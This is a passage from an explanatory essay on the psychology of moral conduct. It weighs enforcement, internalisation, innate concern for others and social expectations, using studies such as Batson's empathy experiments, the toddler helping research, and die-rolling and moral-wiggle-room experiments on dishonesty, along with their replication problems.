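
A correlation of 0.28 is fairly large by the standards of psychology. Ryan and colleagues cite a review of 708 meta-analytic correlations in which three-quarters were below 0.29 and the median was 0.19. Even so, at 0.28, differences in autonomy account for about 8% of the variation in prosocial outcomes, and at 0.16, for less than 3%. The small negative link between autonomy and antisocial outcomes nearly disappeared when Donald and colleagues corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results.

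Most of this evidence comes from people describing themselves. In the correlational studies, participants reported their own autonomy, and only 25 of the 247 correlations between autonomy and prosocial outcomes seem to use ratings by parents, teachers, colleagues or researchers. Donald and colleagues found no significant difference between self-reports and reports by others, which is reassuring, but there were few reports by others. The prosocial outcomes also include feelings such as empathy and attitudes such as opposition to racism. A woman who says she helps people because she cares about them, and also says she is empathetic, may be describing the same self-image twice.

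The evidence for cause and effect is weaker still. In studies that followed people over time, autonomy correlated at 0.25 with later prosocial outcomes. Control correlated at 0.02 with later antisocial outcomes, which is indistinguishable from zero, though that figure comes from only five reports. The correlation of 0.18 in studies that measured control and antisocial outcomes at the same time could arise because aggressive children make their parents more controlling. Donald and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.50 between autonomy and later prosociality in studies that adjusted for how prosocial people were at the start. This is strange, because such an adjustment usually makes a correlation smaller, and the figure comes from a handful of reports.

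Only seven reports described experiments. Six of them tested whether supporting people's autonomy made them more prosocial, and the pooled effect was 1.32 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 2.74. That would be a very large effect, but the interval includes zero, so there may be no effect. Autonomous motives also correlated more strongly with prosocial outcomes (0.32) than support for autonomy did (0.18). The evidence that people with autonomous motives treat others well is stronger than the evidence that parents, teachers and managers can instil those motives by giving reasons and choices.

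### Moral identity

In *The Self-Importance of Moral Identity* (2002), Karl Aquino and Americus Reed measured how far people regard being moral as part of who they are. Their questionnaire lists nine traits (caring, compassionate, fair, friendly, generous, helpful, hardworking, honest and kind) and produces two scores. The internalisation score reflects how central these traits are to a person's private sense of self. The symbolisation score reflects how much she expresses them visibly, such as through the groups she joins. The customer who wants to be honest would score high on internalisation, while one who wants the waiter to see her honesty would score high on symbolisation.

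Aquino and Reed found that adolescents with higher internalisation scores gave more to a food drive. In *Does Moral Identity Effectively Predict Moral Behavior?*, Hertz and Krettenauer (2016) pooled 111 studies and found an average correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and moral behaviour. This is about as strong as most links between personality and conduct, and leaves most of the variation in behaviour unexplained. As with Ryan and Connell's ratings, people who want to look good can inflate their internalisation scores.

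Mariola Paruzel-Czachura and Cillian McHugh compared the two scores across 67 countries in *Who Cares More About Having Moral Traits?* (2026). Their data came from 46,490 adults, according to Petrova's *Women globally place higher importance on moral identity than men* (2026). Within countries, older people scored slightly higher on both. This would fit gradual internalisation, but it could also reflect differences between generations.

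Their results on "tight" cultures, which have strict norms and little tolerance for people who break them, bear more directly on enforcement. If strict enforcement stopped people from making norms their own, internalisation scores should be lower in tight countries. Scores were higher in tighter countries by two measures of tightness, but lower by a third. The associations between culture and moral identity were generally modest. Petrova also notes that a list of traits written in the United States may miss virtues that matter more elsewhere, such as loyalty and religious devotion.

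People may also internalise some kinds of norm more than others. Liu (2022), in *Norm Adherence and Violation*, found in three studies that people's own values drove them to follow moral rules, while concern for the community's judgements and sanctions drove them to follow social conventions. If so, enforcement may explain why people follow conventions, such as dressing properly for a funeral, better than it explains why they follow moral rules, such as not stealing.

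### Guilt as an inner policeman

A defender of enforcement can accept that people behave well in private and still argue that conscience is a form of enforcement inside the person. Guilt hurts, and people learn to avoid it just as they learn to avoid fines. On this view, the customer who returns the money when nobody is looking does so to get rid of an unpleasant feeling that her parents trained into her. Freud's image of the garrison suggests this reading.

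Self-determination theorists accept that people act to avoid guilt under introjected regulation, but not under identified regulation, in which a person acts on a value that she accepts. The two motives can lead to different behaviour when there is an easier way to escape the guilt. Suppose a waiter gives a customer too much change. She could relieve her guilt about keeping it by confessing to a priest, or avoid the guilt by never counting her change. Either would be enough if she only wanted to feel better, but not if she thought it wrong for the waiter to lose money because of his mistake, since he would still be short.

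The experiment by Deci and colleagues with a dull computer task offers some evidence that the difference is real. When the experimenters gave at least two of the three kinds of support for autonomy, the people who later chose to continue the task tended to be those who felt free and thought it worthwhile. With less support, some people still continued, but they tended to be those who felt less free and enjoyed it less. Both groups continued without being told to, apparently for different reasons, though neither had to resist a temptation.

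The larger body of evidence does not help much here, because Donald and colleagues counted guilt and shame as forms of control, together with outside rewards and punishments. Their figures therefore cannot show whether people who act from guilt treat others worse than people who act from conviction. Mathematical models have a similar limitation. In *Proximate and ultimate drivers of norms and norm change*, Alger, Gavrilets and Durkee (2024) describe a person who loses utility of A₁(x − y)² when her action x departs from her own norm y, and A₂(x − ỹ)² when it departs from ỹ, what she believes her peers think she should do. This separates conscience from the fear of disapproval. But it treats her own norm as a source of discomfort that she tries to minimise, so the same formula would fit a woman who returns the money because she believes she should and a woman who returns it to avoid feeling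 guilty.

The comparison with a policeman fails in another respect. Fines deter people because those who obey do not have to pay them. But Wrong points out that, for Freud, the people with the strictest consciences conform most thoroughly and also suffer most from guilt. If Freud was right, obeying one's conscience does not reliably relieve guilt.

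## The case that concern for others needs no enforcement

Enforcement and internalisation both begin with a demand from somebody else. A third group of psychologists thinks that much of morality starts without one. In their view, children mind when someone is hurt or stuck, and they learn a good deal about fairness from dealing with one another. These psychologists think threats and teaching can strengthen or weaken this concern for others but do not create it.

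### Piaget and Kohlberg

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget did part of the research for *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932) by getting boys to teach him to play marbles. He asked them where the rules came from and whether anyone could change them. Younger boys thought the rules came from their fathers, the authorities or God and that nobody could change them, but they broke them constantly. From about the age of ten, boys said players could adopt any rule they all agreed on, and they kept to the rules much better.

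Piaget traced the two attitudes to two kinds of relationship. A father is bigger than his son, knows more and can punish him, so the boy believes his father's commands determine right and wrong. Playmates have to bargain and take turns because they can't command each other, and so they learn why people want rules to be fair. Piaget meant this partly as a reply to Durkheim, who had given the teacher's authority a central place in moral education. If Piaget was right, parents who rely on punishment prolong the first attitude in their children.

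From the late 1950s, the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg extended Piaget's approach to adolescents and adults. He asked boys whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug he could not afford to save his dying wife, and scored their reasons rather than their choice. At stage 1, a boy says Heinz should not steal because he will go to prison. At stage 2, he considers what Heinz stands to gain. Boys at stages 3 and 4 appeal to what others expect of a good person and to the need for law, and the last two stages involve rights and general principles. Glaucon's shepherd and Becker's fare dodger reason no higher than stage 2, so for Kohlberg the enforcement view mainly describes how children reason.

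In a study published in 1983, Kohlberg and his colleagues followed 58 boys for up to 20 years. The boys moved through his stages of moral reasoning in order, and most ended up at stage 3 or 4. But these stages describe how people justify a choice, and someone who can explain why society needs laws may still cheat on his taxes. Kohlberg also conceded a lot to the defenders of enforcement by claiming that everyone's moral reasoning starts with fear of punishment.

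### Would it be all right if the teacher allowed it?

Elliot Turiel, who had worked with Kohlberg, thought such interviews made young children seem more submissive than they are. Heinz's dilemma combines law, property, marriage and death, so Turiel asked about simpler acts. In a typical interview, a child hears about a boy who hits a classmate and another who comes to school in pyjamas. The interviewer asks whether each act is wrong, and then whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it or the school had no rule against it.

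Children as young as three or four tend to say that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting would still be wrong. Donna Weston and Elliot Turiel reported in 1980 that most children aged 5 to 11 thought a school could let its pupils take their clothes off, but not that it could let them hit each other. Children usually explain their answers about hitting by mentioning the victim's pain, and their answers about clothes by mentioning the rule itself. Turiel calls rules like the one against hitting moral and rules like those about clothes conventional. If children thought "wrong" just meant "likely to get me into trouble", they would accept both acts once the teacher allowed them.

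Larry Nucci, a colleague of Turiel's, asked devout Christian and Jewish children in the United States similar questions. Most said that stealing or hitting would still be wrong if God had made no rule against it, but that working on the day of rest would be acceptable. Turiel and Nucci think children work out the moral rules largely from what they see. A child who hits another sees him cry, even if no adult explains anything, but children can't tell by looking at pyjamas that they are wrong for school.

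The main objections come from research in other cultures. In the 1980s, Richard Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller interviewed people in Chicago and Bhubaneswar, India. Hindu participants thought it gravely wrong for an eldest son to have his hair cut and eat chicken the day after his father's death, and many denied that anyone could change the rule. The rule is therefore moral by Turiel's test, although most Americans would see no victim. Turiel and his colleagues replied that the participants believed the son was endangering his father's soul. If so, Indians and Americans agree that harm matters but disagree about what causes it.

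This reply works less well for a 1993 study in which Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias told people in Brazil and Philadelphia stories designed to leave out harm. In one, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. Poorer participants in both countries often condemned such acts as wrong everywhere, while well-off students in Philadelphia mostly treated them as matters of custom or personal choice.

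Authority can also affect how people judge real harm. Daniel Fessler and colleagues reported in 2015 that people in seven societies, most of them small-scale, often judged acts such as theft and assault less severely if they had happened long ago or far away, or if an important person had approved of them. Turiel's distinction between the two kinds of rule is therefore less sharp than he first thought. Children do still condemn some acts, especially those with an obvious victim, for reasons that don't depend on a teacher's permission. But a child who tells an interviewer that hitting is wrong may still hit, so the interviews need support from studies of how children behave.

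### Toddlers who help

Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, tested 24 infants aged 18 months, most of whom could barely talk. Each infant watched a man run into difficulties, such as dropping a marker he couldn't reach or bumping into the closed doors of a cabinet with his hands full of magazines. In the control versions, he threw the marker down on purpose, or bumped into the doors while trying to put the magazines on top of the cabinet. An infant who simply liked fetching things or opening doors would have done so in both versions.

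In six of the ten tasks, infants did the helpful thing significantly more often when the man needed help than when he didn't, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. They usually acted within ten seconds, before he had looked at them or said anything, and he never praised or rewarded them. Three young human-raised chimpanzees also fetched things their keeper was reaching for, though they did not reliably help in the other kinds of task. If chimpanzees help at all, moral teaching cannot be the only source of helping.

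Warneken and Tomasello argue that infants of 18 months are too young to have had much verbal encouragement to help. But *Happily Unhelpful*, which examines what parents say about helping at home, finds that parents widely praise even the youngest helpers, including those who get in the way. Toddlers may therefore have learned to expect praise for helping. However, *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016) summarises research in which toddlers, unlike preschoolers, helped whether or not anyone was watching or thanked them. They even helped an adult who was facing away and did not know she needed help. Praise could explain this only if it had already turned helping into a habit.

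Psychologists have also used rewards to study why children help. If an adult starts rewarding a child who already helps because she likes helping or cares about the other person, the child may come to see helping as a way to earn things, and help less once the rewards stop. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect. Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, looked for it in 36 children. Whenever a child handed back a dropped object, the experimenter gave her a cube that worked an attractive jingling machine, praised her, or took the object without comment, depending on her group. After helping five times, each child had nine more chances to help, now without cubes or praise and with a musical toy to distract her.

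Children who had received no response helped in 89% of these later trials, those who had received praise in 81%, and those who had received cubes in 53%. Only two of the children who received cubes stopped helping altogether, so the cubes did not destroy the motive. The groups were small, with 12 children in each. All the children had already shown that they were willing to help, so rewards might affect reluctant children differently.

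A similar experiment with older children supports the finding. In *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016) had children work with a puppet to obtain marbles, of which the child got three and the puppet one. Across two studies with 96 children in total, those who had received gifts for sharing later shared less than those who had received praise or nothing. At the end of the first study, each child got six stickers and could give some to the puppet. Five of the 16 rewarded children kept them all, compared with one of the 16 praised children and none of those who had received nothing. The effect remained in the second study, where the experimenter gave the gifts instead of the puppet, which suggests that the children were not simply punishing the puppet for no longer giving them gifts.

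Direct replications of the toddler experiment are scarce. Zapata (2024), in *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas*, repeated the procedure with four-year-olds and found that none of the rewarded children stopped helping. This is weak evidence against the original result, because most rewarded children in that experiment also kept helping, but less often. *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* cites another experiment, in which more four- and five-year-olds helped after hearing that they would get a reward. Both this finding and the original one could be true, since a reward may increase helping while it is on offer and reduce it afterwards.

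Even if these findings hold up, toddlers may help because they enjoy handing things over, as they enjoy drawing, rather than because they care about the people they help. *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped* (Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello, 2012) tried to separate concern from the wish to be the helper by measuring the pupils of 36 two-year-olds, since pupils widen when a person is aroused. The children saw a man drop a crayon or a can that he needed and reach for it. Parents let 12 of the children help and held the rest back. Of those held back, 12 saw another adult help the man and 12 saw nobody help him.

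The children's pupils were on average 11% wider afterwards than before when nobody had helped, and 4% wider when either the child or the other adult had helped. Hepach and colleagues concluded that the children wanted the man to get help and did not mind who gave it. If the children had wanted credit, their pupils should have stayed wider when the other adult helped instead.

In *Intrinsic Altruism or Social Motivation*, Pletti, Scheel and Paulus (2017) dispute that children's widened pupils show concern for others. Pupils also widen with surprise, attention and mental effort, and a child who wanted to join in, or just to see the tower of cans finished, would also have been restless while a can lay on the floor. In *Young Children Want to See Others Get the Help They Need*, Hepach, Vaish and colleagues (2016) had tried to rule out a liking for order as the explanation. Children's arousal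 rose when one adult responded inappropriately to another's need, but not in a comparable scene without people.

The same work included an experiment in which children with wider pupils were quicker to help. But Pletti and colleagues point out that only half of the 12 objects on the floor were relevant to the adult's task. Children who first picked up an irrelevant object had been just as aroused as the others, and children kept collecting objects after the adult had everything she needed. They seem to have been playing more than helping.

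Pletti and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which two- and three-year-olds believed they had spilled water on the experimenter's playground. The children stayed aroused when another adult got to the towel first. Hepach's team attributed this to guilt, while Pletti and colleagues think the children were worried about the consequences for themselves. Guilt seems at least as plausible, because someone who has caused damage has a reason to want to repair it herself. Pletti and colleagues' stronger objection is that each experiment used new manipulations and nobody had directly replicated any of the results.

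Whether toddlers help out of moral concern or because they like company hardly matters to the enforcement view, since neither motive is fear of punishment. It matters a good deal to the claim that toddlers have moral concern, which the pupil studies have not yet established.

### Infants and the hill

In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom seemed to have found a moral preference at an even earlier age. They showed infants a wooden circle with eyes that tried to climb a hill. One shape pushed it up and another pushed it back down. Given a choice between the two shapes, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Parents are very unlikely to have taught six-month-olds this preference.

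Other laboratories had trouble repeating this. In one attempt, for which Hamlin gave detailed advice, 16 of 32 children aged 14 to 16 months reached for the helper, as expected by chance. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* describes a much larger test by 37 laboratories on five continents. Of the 1,018 infants tested, aged about 5.5 to 10.5 months, 567 provided usable data. About half of those who saw the climber chose the helper. Among those who saw the shapes push a lifeless object instead, about 56% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither result differed reliably from chance.

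A preference as strong as the original would very likely have shown up in a sample of this size. Infants might still show a weaker preference, develop one later or show it in other tasks, but the hill experiment no longer gives much support to the idea of an inborn moral sense. The findings on toddlers do not depend on that experiment.

### Batson's experiments on empathy

With adults, the main obstacle to this case is that apparent concern for others may be a subtler form of self-interest. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), the American psychologist C. Daniel Batson quotes La Rochefoucauld's view that even the most disinterested love is a bargain from which we hope to gain. Someone who helps a person in distress may want to avoid blame or to stop feeling upset by what they see. Batson proposes instead, in his empathy–altruism hypothesis, that sympathy for someone in need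 produces a desire for that person's welfare as an end in itself.

To test whether people help to relieve their own distress or to end the other person's suffering, Batson varied how easily they could get away. Someone who is merely upset can get relief by leaving, if leaving is easy, but that won't satisfy someone who wants the suffering to stop. In the first experiment of *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981), 44 women students watched what they took to be a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. Elaine found the shocks very unpleasant, and the experimenter asked each observer whether she would take Elaine's place. Some observers knew they could leave if they refused, while others knew they would have to keep watching. Batson and his colleagues also varied the observers' sympathy by showing them a questionnaire that made Elaine's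 values and interests look either very like or very unlike their own. Combining the two variations gave four groups of 11 women.

| Share who offered to take Elaine's place | Elaine seemed different (low sympathy) | Elaine seemed similar (high sympathy) |
|---|---|---|
| Observer could leave | 18% | 91% |
| Observer had to keep watching | 64% | 82% |

Women with little sympathy mostly left when they could, as an egoist would predict, but nearly all of those with more sympathy stayed to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* reports that Batson's team found the same pattern with other victims and other means of escape. The pattern did not hold when they described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful". Even sympathetic participants were then less willing to help if they could leave, so the concern may be real, but it weakens when helping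 would hurt.

An egoist can reply that leaving the room does not erase the memory. Few people could walk away from their own mother in distress and feel fine afterwards. Stocks and colleagues therefore varied how easily participants thought they could forget the victim, and found that sympathetic people tended to help even when they expected to forget.

Batson's team tested the role of blame in a similar way. In two experiments, some participants believed that nobody would ever know whether they had agreed to help, and those with more sympathy were still more likely to agree. The team also tested the role of guilt, because conscience might itself be only a form of enforcement. In research published in 1988, they told some participants that most people before them had refused, which gave them an excuse to refuse too. The excuse reduced helping among people with little sympathy but made much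 less difference to those with a lot.

In 1987 Robert Cialdini, another American social psychologist, suggested a different egoistic explanation, that sympathy makes people sad and they help to cheer themselves up. He and his colleagues gave participants a placebo and told some of them that it had temporarily fixed their mood, so that helping could not improve it. Sympathetic participants who were told this helped less. Batson's team replied in 1989 with experiments in which participants expected something else to cheer them up soon, whether they helped or not. If they had only wanted to feel better, they could have waited, but the sympathetic ones still helped more.

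Ten years after his first challenge, Cialdini argued that people help those with whom they feel "oneness". He and his colleagues asked participants which of several pairs of circles, overlapping to different degrees, represented their relationship with the person in need, and how far they would use the word "we". These answers seemed to account for helping, and sympathy had no effect of its own. Cialdini argued that help is not really selfless if the helper no longer distinguishes herself from the person she helps.

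Batson's team criticised the methods and ran two experiments of their own, in which sympathy again played a clear role. The encyclopedia adds the philosophical objection that helping is selfish in the relevant sense only if the helper thinks she literally is the other person, which overlapping circles cannot show. A mother who says "we" about herself and her son doesn't expect to feel his toothache. Even if Cialdini was right about oneness, people don't have to be threatened to feel it.

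Most of these experiments were small. McAuliffe and colleagues strengthened the basic finding in 2018 with a preregistered online study of 680 people, which again linked sympathy to helping. According to the encyclopedia, Batson never ruled out that people helped because they feared a watching God. Believers might expect God to be especially displeased if they abandoned someone they pitied.

In a 2009 discussion on the National Humanities Center's website, Batson said that a good deal of helping is plainly not altruistic, and agreed that much of the helping by children and other primates probably does not come from empathy. He also found that sympathy can conflict with fairness. In a 1995 experiment by Batson and his colleagues, participants could move a seriously ill girl called Sheri up a waiting list, ahead of children who needed treatment more or had waited longer. About a third of those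 who tried to stay objective moved her up, compared with nearly three-quarters of those who had imagined how she felt. Participants needed no enforcement to care about Sheri, but treating the other children fairly required them to keep to the order of the list.

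## The case that conduct follows social expectations and self-image

Sympathy gave Batson's participants a reason to move Sheri up the waiting list, so those who left her where she was must have had some other motive. Defenders of the fourth view think it came from social expectations and self-image, which they believe guide most people, rather than enforcement or principle. If the restaurant customer moved to a town where everyone pocketed extra change, she would probably start to do the same, even if the risk of punishment were no lower.

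### Rules that people follow if others do

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri suggests that people often conform to norms automatically, with no obvious incentive and no personal commitment to what the norm stands for. Beliefs about other people support this habit, and a person may notice those beliefs only when they turn out to be false. Bicchieri rejects the idea that people conform either because they fear sanctions or because they have internalised the norm.

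The book's opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, defines a social norm as a rule that enough people in a population know applies to a certain kind of situation and prefer to follow on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it, which Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation. They must also believe that enough others think they ought to follow it, which she calls a normative expectation. Some people also need to believe that others may punish or reward them. A social norm can therefore exist even if nobody follows it, because everyone may be willing to follow it if others do but believe that others don't.

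To distinguish social norms from moral ones, Bicchieri asks what someone would do if these beliefs changed. If a man who always tells the truth discovers that the people around him lie all the time, and decides that it would be stupid to stay honest, truth-telling was a social norm for him. Most people see killing differently. Bicchieri says that she would feel repugnance at taking a life even in Hobbes's state of nature, where there are no rules or rights. Other people's restraint was never her reason for not killing, so the rule is a moral norm for her. Because the difference lies in a person's attitude to the rule, truth-telling could be a social norm for one person and a moral norm for another.

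Bicchieri weakens the distinction by conceding that someone living among daily violence that everybody condones might first resist it, then join in, and eventually feel no remorse. If so, even obedience to the rule against killing may depend on other people's conduct, and a person who says she would obey it regardless may be wrong about herself.

The theory also overlaps with its rivals. Bicchieri thinks some people conform from fear or a wish to please, and she expects them to comply less when nobody can identify them. Others conform because they find the expectation reasonable, which sounds much like internalisation, but even they will stop if they learn that nobody else is complying. Their guilt is also conditional, so a man who has often been lied to will not feel guilty about lying in return, because he thinks the others have no right to expect the truth from him.

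Bicchieri suggests a way to tell a norm follower from someone who cares about the other person. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect, but a lone defector gets $4 and leaves the other with nothing. The experimenter then tells one player that her partner will have to do the opposite of whatever she does, so she can only cheat or let herself be cheated. A benevolent player should prefer to be cheated, as long as it does not cost her too much. Someone who cooperates only because it is the norm has no reason to cooperate here, since her partner would defect.

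Expectations can also sustain a norm that most people dislike. In Bicchieri's example, many women in a community would rather not wear a veil, but each takes the others' veils as a sign of religious conviction and assumes that they expect her to wear one. These women have not internalised the norm, and they may overestimate how many people would blame them for breaking it. Experimenters have since measured how far rule-following depends on beliefs like these.

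### What a good deed signals

Bicchieri leaves open why people should care what others expect. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, offer one answer, which is that conduct reveals character. In their model, a person does good for its own sake, for payment, and for what it will lead people to think of her. In slightly simplified notation, she chooses how much good to do, a, to maximise

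U = (g + my)a − C(a) + sE(g) − tE(m).

Here g is how much she cares about the good deed, m is how much she cares about money, y is the payment for each unit of good, and C(a) is how burdensome the effort is for her. Nobody else can see g or m. E(g) is observers' estimate of how public-spirited she is, given what she did and what she was paid, and E(m) is their estimate of how greedy she is. The weights s and t measure how much she cares about each of these opinions.

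Payment makes the deed worth more to her but also makes it harder to interpret. An unpaid volunteer must care about the cause or about her image, while a paid one may just want the money. Suppose that g and m vary equally across people and are unrelated to each other. The weight that observers give to her contribution as evidence of public spirit is then 1/(1 + y²), which falls from 1 without payment to a half when y is 1 and a fifth when y is 2. If C(a) is a²/2, the averages of g and m are 4 and 1, s is 4 and t is 0, the average contribution is

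4 + y + 4/(1 + y²).

This comes to 8 without payment, 7 with a payment of 1, and 6.8 with a payment of 2. People do more than they would unpaid only if the payment is above about 3.7.

Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment in which Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson invited 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Without payment, 52% of the women and 28% of the men agreed. An offer of about $7 cut the women's rate to 30%, while the men's rose to 37%, an increase small enough to be due to chance. When people could give the money to a cancer charity, the women's rate returned to 53%. The model can explain this if women have more to lose by seeming uncaring, but Bénabou and Tirole assume that difference rather than measuring it.

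The model also explains why people behave well where others do, without assuming that they like to conform. The few who refuse to give to an office collection look stingy if nearly everyone else gives, but if hardly anyone gives, colleagues learn little about a person from her refusal, though giving may earn her some honour. The same people could therefore end up with nearly everyone giving or hardly anyone giving.

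Bénabou and Tirole explain good conduct in private by suggesting that people observe themselves. A woman may forget exactly why she returned the money, but she will remember that she returned it, and will later take this as evidence that she is honest. The formula stays the same, except that E(g) is now her later opinion of herself. This makes the model flexible, but it also means the formula cannot show whether she cares about her self-image or her reputation.

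### Flipping a coin and ignoring it

If people mainly want to think well of themselves, we would expect them to cheat when they can do so without feeling like cheats. Batson's experiments on sympathy are among the best evidence for altruism, but his experiments on fairness were much less encouraging. *In a Very Different Voice* (1997), which he wrote with colleagues, reports an experiment in which each student divided two tasks between herself and another student. One task gave a chance of winning a prize, and the other was dull and offered nothing. The other student would never know that anyone had made a choice. Of the first 20 students, 16 took the better task, though only one said afterwards that this was the moral thing to do.

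The experimenters then told another 20 students that most people thought it fairest to give both participants an equal chance, and provided a coin. Ten students flipped it in private, and nine of those ten took the better task. The chance of a fair coin favouring at least nine of the ten is only about 1%, so some of them almost certainly ignored the result. Sie (2015), in *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*, reports that the students who took the better task after flipping rated the morality of their choice 7.11 out of 9 on average, while those who took it without flipping rated theirs 3.56.

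Batson calls the wish to appear moral without making the sacrifices that morality requires "moral hypocrisy". His team wondered whether students were misreading the coin, perhaps by deciding what heads meant after it had landed. In *Moral Hypocrisy* (1999), they labelled its two sides, but the results were still unfair. Allocations after a flip became fair when the team put a mirror in the room. Batson thought that students had been avoiding comparing their conduct with their standards, and that seeing themselves forced them to do so. But when nobody had mentioned fairness beforehand, the mirror instead led some students to decide that taking the better task was the right thing to do.

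In *Moral hypocrisy* (2002), Batson, Thompson and Chen checked whether the high ratings came from students who had won the coin toss honestly, and found no sign that they did. According to Sie, the experimenters secretly watched the students, and those who flipped the coin and cheated still rated themselves at 5.56, compared with 3.89 for those who took the better task without flipping. The appearance of fairness seems to have made students feel better about cheating.

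Sie doubts that the students who simply took the better task did anything wrong. Someone who spots a bracelet on the pavement need not share it with a person who arrives a moment later. By asking about fairness, the experimenters may have suggested a duty that nobody would normally recognise. This reasonably defends the students who never touched the coin, but it does little to excuse those who flipped it and ignored the result. Those students may, though, have hoped to win honestly and looked for an excuse only when they lost.

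In *Moral masquerades*, Batson (2008) concluded that he and his colleagues had found little evidence of people wanting to uphold a principle for its own sake. These experiments are limited evidence about morality in general, because they tested how students share out a raffle ticket and the groups were small, often with about ten people in each key condition.

### Choosing not to know

People can also protect their self-image by not finding out how their choices affect others. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang let students decide how much they and an anonymous partner would earn. Option A gave the student $6 and the partner $1, while option B gave them $5 each. Most chose option B.

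In another version, the student still earned $6 from A and $5 from B, but a coin toss had determined whether her partner's payments were as before or swapped. If they were swapped, A was better for both of them. She could click a button to find out, at no cost. A student who cared about her partner's earnings would click, but many did not.

Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the experiment with 54 students. They thought that some people in the original might just have been saving a click, so they made everyone open one of two folders, whether they wanted the information or not. They also made sure that even the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what.

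| Experiment | Chose the equal split when the payments were known | Chose not to find out when they were hidden | Chose the equal split when hidden payments were in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana and colleagues | 74% | 44% | 37% |
| Larson and Capra | 78% | 53% | 22% |

*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) supports the main finding with a larger sample, pooling 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this type. About 40% avoided information they could easily have had, and the chance to avoid it reduced generous choices by 15.6 percentage points.

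Outside the laboratory, too, people sometimes avoid a duty by avoiding the facts. Bicchieri retells the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers in Uganda, though other anthropologists have disputed this account. Turnbull said that the Ik mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and later claim a favour, and hunted in secret to avoid sharing. On his account, they arranged their lives so that the norms of sharing and returning favours never applied, rather than breaking them.

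Dana and colleagues say that the students' preference for fairness was an illusion. In *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, Spiekermann (2013) mentions another possibility, that some people sincerely think fairness demands a sacrifice only when they know someone will otherwise lose. Such a person has a conveniently narrow idea of fairness but is not pretending to be fair. In practice, this sincere belief is hard to distinguish from pretence, because people are good at believing in rules that suit them.

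People's beliefs about what others expect may partly be a product of what they want to do, which is a difficulty for anyone who explains conduct by social expectations. In an experiment by Bicchieri and Alex Chavez, one player could propose splitting $10 equally, splitting it $8 to $2 in her own favour, or letting a coin decide between the two. If the other player refused, neither got anything. Spiekermann reports that 81% of proposers thought the coin was fair. Proposers guessed that 76% of receivers would call it fair, but only 51% did.

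### Private dice

In 2013 the economists Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi published a simple way to measure lying. Each of 389 participants in Switzerland rolled a die in private and reported the result. Reporting a 1 to 5 earned that many francs, and reporting a 6 earned nothing. The experimenters could not tell whether any particular person was lying, but if everyone had been honest, each number would have been reported about 17% of the time.

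Of the participants, 35% reported a 5 and only about 6% reported a 6. About one in six honest participants would have rolled a 6, so if everyone who reported a 6 was honest, about 39% of all participants would have told the truth whatever they rolled. About 20% seem to have lied for as much money as possible. Others lied for less, since about 27% reported a 4, well above the one in six expected if everyone were honest, although a 5 would have paid more and carried no more risk of punishment.

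In 2019, Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond pooled 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and raising the stakes made little difference. Becker's rule predicts that everyone will claim the maximum, because the chance of conviction is zero.

Abeler and his colleagues also ran new experiments to find out why people hold back from lying. Participants lied less when the researchers could later check the true result, even though lying still carried no penalty. Changing what participants believed about other people's reports had no clear effect. The researchers concluded that people want both to be honest and to seem honest. This supports the fourth view's claim about image, but not the claim that people are honest only if they think others are.

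In *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (2008), Mazar, Amir and Ariely had already proposed an explanation for small lies, which they call self-concept maintenance. People cheat enough to profit, but not so much that they have to stop thinking of themselves as honest. They manage this partly by not thinking about their standards and partly by reclassifying what they do. A man who would never take ten cents from the office cash box may take home a pencil worth ten cents without thinking of it as theft.

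The theory implies that reminding people of their standards should reduce cheating. In Mazar and colleagues' best-known experiment, students marked their own answers to a set of number puzzles and could exaggerate their scores. Those who had first tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed about 1.5 fewer correct answers than those who had recalled ten books they read at school. In 2018, 25 laboratories repeated the experiment with 5,786 participants and failed to replicate this result. In the main analysis, people who could cheat claimed 0.11 more correct answers after recalling the Commandments than after recalling books, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

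In 2012 Mazar, Ariely and three other researchers reported a related finding, that people are more honest on a form if they sign it at the top, before filling it in, than at the bottom. The same team and two colleagues announced in 2020 that they could not replicate the result. In 2021 the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the data for one of the original experiments, in which drivers told an insurer how far they had driven, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

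These failures remove the best-known evidence that moral reminders make people honest. They do not affect the finding that many people tell small lies when they could safely tell bigger ones. But people might also tell small lies because they want to look honest to the experimenter, who may find a reported 4 less suspicious than a 5.

### Lost wallets

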